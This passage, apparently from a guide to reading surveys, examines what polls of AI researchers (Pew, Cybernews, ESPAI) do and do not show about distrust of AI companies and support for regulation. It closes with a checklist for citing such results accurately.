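The phrase "sound alarm" also fits some answers better than others. Of the respondents, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Together they make up nearly two thirds, but a person can find something somewhat plausible without being alarmed by it. A journalist could also have written "AI researchers more hopeful than worried" from the same survey, because 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be very or fairly good and 29.1% expected it to be bad.

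Sandle also presented the survey as a sign that worry has spread beyond safety campaigners. The survey covers only one date, so it can't show that worry has spread. ESPAI's 2023 round, in which 35% wanted slower progress, is the obvious comparison, but AI Impacts asked about AI in general and offered different answer options. Researchers may well have become more cautious since then, but these two surveys can't show by how much.

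The Cybernews survey did not measure whether researchers distrust AI companies, so it can't be used as evidence that they do. The reports describe no question about how companies behave. The closest thing was an answer option for the largest risk, which 28.2% of respondents chose. That option combined the concentration of power in a few companies or institutions with economic disruption and weaker institutions, so someone who chose it may have been thinking of unemployment.

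A better headline would be "56 of 102 AI researchers in online survey want slower development or a temporary pause". It is dull but accurate, and it lets readers see how small the survey was.

### From distrust to regulation

Results on trust in companies have an obvious use in debates on regulation. A politician might argue:

> Most AI experts doubt that companies will act responsibly. These experts understand AI better than anyone, so they are probably right. The companies will not correct themselves, but the government can make them. Congress should therefore regulate AI.

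The opening sentence is accurate for the Pew survey's respondents, 55% of whom had little or no confidence in US companies. The rest of the argument needs evidence from other sources.

#### Are the experts probably right?

Few researchers see AI companies make decisions, and most learn about those decisions largely from the news, as everyone else does. Politicians may therefore learn little new from researchers' distrust of the companies.

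The value of their distrust depends on how likely it would be if the companies were in fact responsible. Suppose that a politician starts out thinking it equally likely that the companies are responsible or irresponsible. She expects a majority of researchers to distrust irresponsible companies with a probability of 90%. But she thinks that bad publicity might well turn a majority against responsible companies too, with a probability of 60%. After reading that a majority distrust them, she should put the chance that they are irresponsible at

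0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

A survey finding that most researchers distrust an AI company is stronger evidence against the company if researchers can observe its decisions. For example, if half of AI companies are irresponsible, and a survey would find that most researchers distrust a company 90% of the time when it is irresponsible and 60% of the time when it is responsible, this finding raises the probability that the company is irresponsible from 50% to only 60%. If researchers could observe companies' decisions, they would rarely distrust responsible ones. With 15% in place of 60%, the probability would rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.15), or about 86%. The percentage of researchers who distrust the company could be identical in both cases.

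One answer to this objection is that researchers are experts on part of the question. They can read the safety tests that a company publishes and judge whether those tests would detect the relevant dangers. A survey could include this question, and it would be strong evidence if most researchers thought the tests inadequate. Some researchers also have inside knowledge, and 39% of the company staff in Pew's sample lacked confidence in companies too.

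A politician could also accept the objection and use it to argue for regulation. If even people who understand the technology cannot tell whether companies act responsibly, companies should have to reveal more about what they do. This argument would justify rules on disclosure and outside inspection, but not a ban or a licensing requirement. It requires only that outsiders lack information and that the harm could be large enough for them to need it.

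#### Will companies correct themselves?

Distrust of companies does not by itself show that they need a regulator. A careless company may lose customers, staff or lawsuits, and this might be enough to change its behaviour. People who think so can point to companies that have backed down after their employees protested.

Tegmark believes that company leaders have the best intentions, but that competition makes it hard for them to resist commercial and geopolitical pressure. "No player can pause alone," he writes. If he is right, a binding rule for all companies could help even if every researcher trusted every chief executive. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers Palisade interviewed, disagrees and argues that any company could simply stop.

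The disagreement between Irving and Tegmark matters more for policy than the level of trust does. If Irving is right, pressure on a single company can work, but if Tegmark is right, a company that gives in will merely fall behind a less careful competitor. A survey could ask researchers what they expect competitors to do when one company delays a release for safety reasons. Company researchers would have useful knowledge here because they follow their competitors closely.

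#### Can the government make them?

McClain and colleagues also asked about regulation, and the results seem to point in two directions.

| Answer | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned that the US government will not go far enough in regulating the use of AI | 56% | 58% |
| More concerned that it will go too far | 28% | 21% |
| Not sure which concerns them more | 16% | 21% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

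The "not sure" figures given here come from the tables of full results at the end of the Pew report. Anyone quoting them should use those tables, because the text of one chapter has the figures reversed.

Experts were twice as likely to fear too little regulation as too much. But most doubted that the government could regulate well, and only 13% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in its ability to do so. An opponent of regulation can therefore argue that experts trust the government hardly more than they trust the companies.

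The best reply is that the two questions measure different things. One is about which mistake the government is more likely to make, or which would be worse, and the other is about how well it will do the job. Someone who expects the government to do too little has good reason to lack confidence in it, so their low confidence would be a complaint about weak regulation, not an argument against regulation.

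One academic whom Pew interviewed thought that members of Congress "don't understand it at all" and doubted that they could bring in enough specialists, but still called regulation very important. Another expert, at a non-profit organisation, worried that too much regulation would leave the country behind but found a complete absence of guardrails "wild".

If 56% fear too little regulation and 53% lack confidence in the government, the share who hold both views is between 9% (56 + 53 − 100) and 53%. The published percentages do not narrow it further. The public's answers show more clearly that the two views can go together. Among Republicans, 70% lacked confidence in the government and 55% feared that it would not go far enough, so at least a quarter held both views.

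A politician who wants to say that experts distrust companies, fear too little regulation and have some confidence in the government should ask Pew how many respondents held all three opinions. Those who did were certainly a minority, because only about 43% of the experts had even some confidence in the government.

Another difficulty is that McClain and colleagues asked about regulating the *use* of AI and did not mention its development. An expert who wants strict limits on facial recognition by the police could have answered "not go far enough" while opposing any rule on how laboratories train their models. The question also had no option for people who expected the government to get regulation about right. The result is good evidence that these experts were not generally hostile to regulation, but it does little to show that they would support any particular bill.

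The 56% figure is also more than two years old. The experts answered between August and October 2024, before that year's presidential election. Since then, President Donald Trump has signed executive orders to limit regulation by the states, according to TVW. The federal government relies on a voluntary arrangement under which developers let US intelligence agencies examine advanced models before release. The 56% therefore doesn't measure the experts' opinion of the present arrangement, though those who feared too little regulation in 2024 may feel that events have proved them right.

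In the 2019 survey, researchers trusted the US government less than they trusted Google or OpenAI, but they trusted the European Union and a hypothetical AI research body like CERN more than any company. A politician who relies on researchers' trust should therefore consider an international body or independent inspectors as regulators, and not assume that any outsider is better than the companies. But researchers might trust such bodies less once those bodies had to make unpopular decisions.

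Some sceptics say regulation could help the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and paperwork that smaller competitors cannot. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". This objection should most worry people who distrust the big companies, since a badly designed law would give those companies even more power. Legislators can reduce this risk by applying the strictest rules only to the largest developers, although a company that grows past the size limit would then face a sudden rise in costs.

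The survey results support a more modest version of the politician's argument. Many experts who answered lacked confidence in the companies, and more respondents feared too little regulation than too much. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the experts were right about the companies. Together, these points make a reasonable case for requiring companies to show independent inspectors how they test their models. They do not settle who the inspectors should be or what should happen when a company fails.

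### How to cite a result

Before citing a survey of researchers, a writer should find six pieces of information. The table applies them to an invented but fairly typical sentence: "Most AI researchers don't trust AI companies to put safety first, so Congress must act."

| What to check | What a writer should do | What the check shows here |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Describe the people who answered, not everyone they might represent | 1,013 US-based authors and speakers from AI conferences |
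| Date | Give the dates of the fieldwork, not of publication | August to October 2024 |
| Wording | Quote the words that people were judging | Confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", with no mention of putting safety first |
| Response rate | Give the rate and check what it counts | 12% of the people on Pew's list who may have been eligible |
| Answer categories | Show which answers the percentage combines | 39% "not too much" and 16% "none"; another 27% had "some" |
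| Inference | Separate the result from the writer's own conclusion | The experts did not give an opinion on any action by Congress |

The wording matters most in this case. No amount of detail about the sample would rescue the phrase "put safety first", because Pew did not ask about it. The writer has to change the claim itself:

Between August and October 2024, 1,013 US-based authors and speakers from AI conferences answered a survey by McClain and colleagues at Pew Research Center, a response rate of 12%. Of these respondents, 55% had "not too much" confidence (39%) or none (16%) in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In this writer's view, that lack of confidence is a reason for Congress to require independent inspections.

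A full description of the survey result is too long for a speech or a headline. A speaker could say, "Just over half of the AI experts who answered a 2024 Pew survey had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly," and put the other details in the written version. The words to keep in an even shorter version are "who answered" and "responsibly".
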